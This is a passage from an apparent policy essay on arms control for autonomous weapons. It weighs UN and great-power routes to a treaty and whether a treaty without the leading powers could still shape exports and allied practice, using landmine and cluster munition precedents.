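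Willing states could instead negotiate on their own, as they did over landmines, or go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could start from a United Nations (2025) working paper that combines prohibitions on some systems with restrictions on others, a two-tier structure that the ICRC also supports. They could also restore what the Geneva group removed, including the clause on mission parameters and the review of modified weapons.

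A bargain between the leading powers would need fewer countries to sign, an advantage that Lamberth and Scharre see in Cold War arms control. A few nuclear powers could agree among themselves to ban AI from launch decisions. They couldn't ban learning in small drones that way, because it needs only cheap computers and Ukraine, Türkiye and many others could develop it. The leading powers might also agree on a hotline, since neither side would have to give up a weapon.

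### Whether a treaty without those powers would matter

The case for going ahead without the leading powers is that a treaty can affect states that never join it. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty, yet in 2014 it limited its use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula. It also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, but the last US manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016 after orders fell and the US government held up sales to Saudi Arabia. The treaty was at most one cause of Textron's decision, but it had reduced the number of possible customers.

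Customers and allies might have more influence over learning drones than public disapproval would. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to treaty members would have to offer a version that didn't learn on board, or that recorded every change, and might find it cheaper to build only that version. Countries that host foreign forces have influence too. Gallego warned that an incident could lead governments to restrict or revoke American access, bases or overflight rights. A treaty could give those governments a common standard for what they allow on their territory.

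However, both American examples weakened under the pressure of war. Washington dropped its landmine limit in 2020 and restored it in 2022. It then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. A treaty without the leading powers also lacks the reciprocity that Lamberth and Scharre consider the main reason states comply. Members that feel threatened may leave, as several of Russia's neighbours decided to do with the landmine treaty. Wide support also doesn't guarantee that the leading powers will join later. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

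Software also lacks the visible evidence that helped the campaigns against mines and cluster bombs. People can recognise a mine and the injuries it causes, but nobody looking at a burnt-out recovery vehicle can tell that the drone learned to attack it the night before, so a campaign would have little to photograph. For this reason, a treaty among willing states would probably change what companies sell and what allies permit before it changed what Russia or the United States fields for its own use. It could still affect exports considerably, because many armies buy their drones abroad, but a state that builds its own and expects to fight soon would have little reason to follow it.
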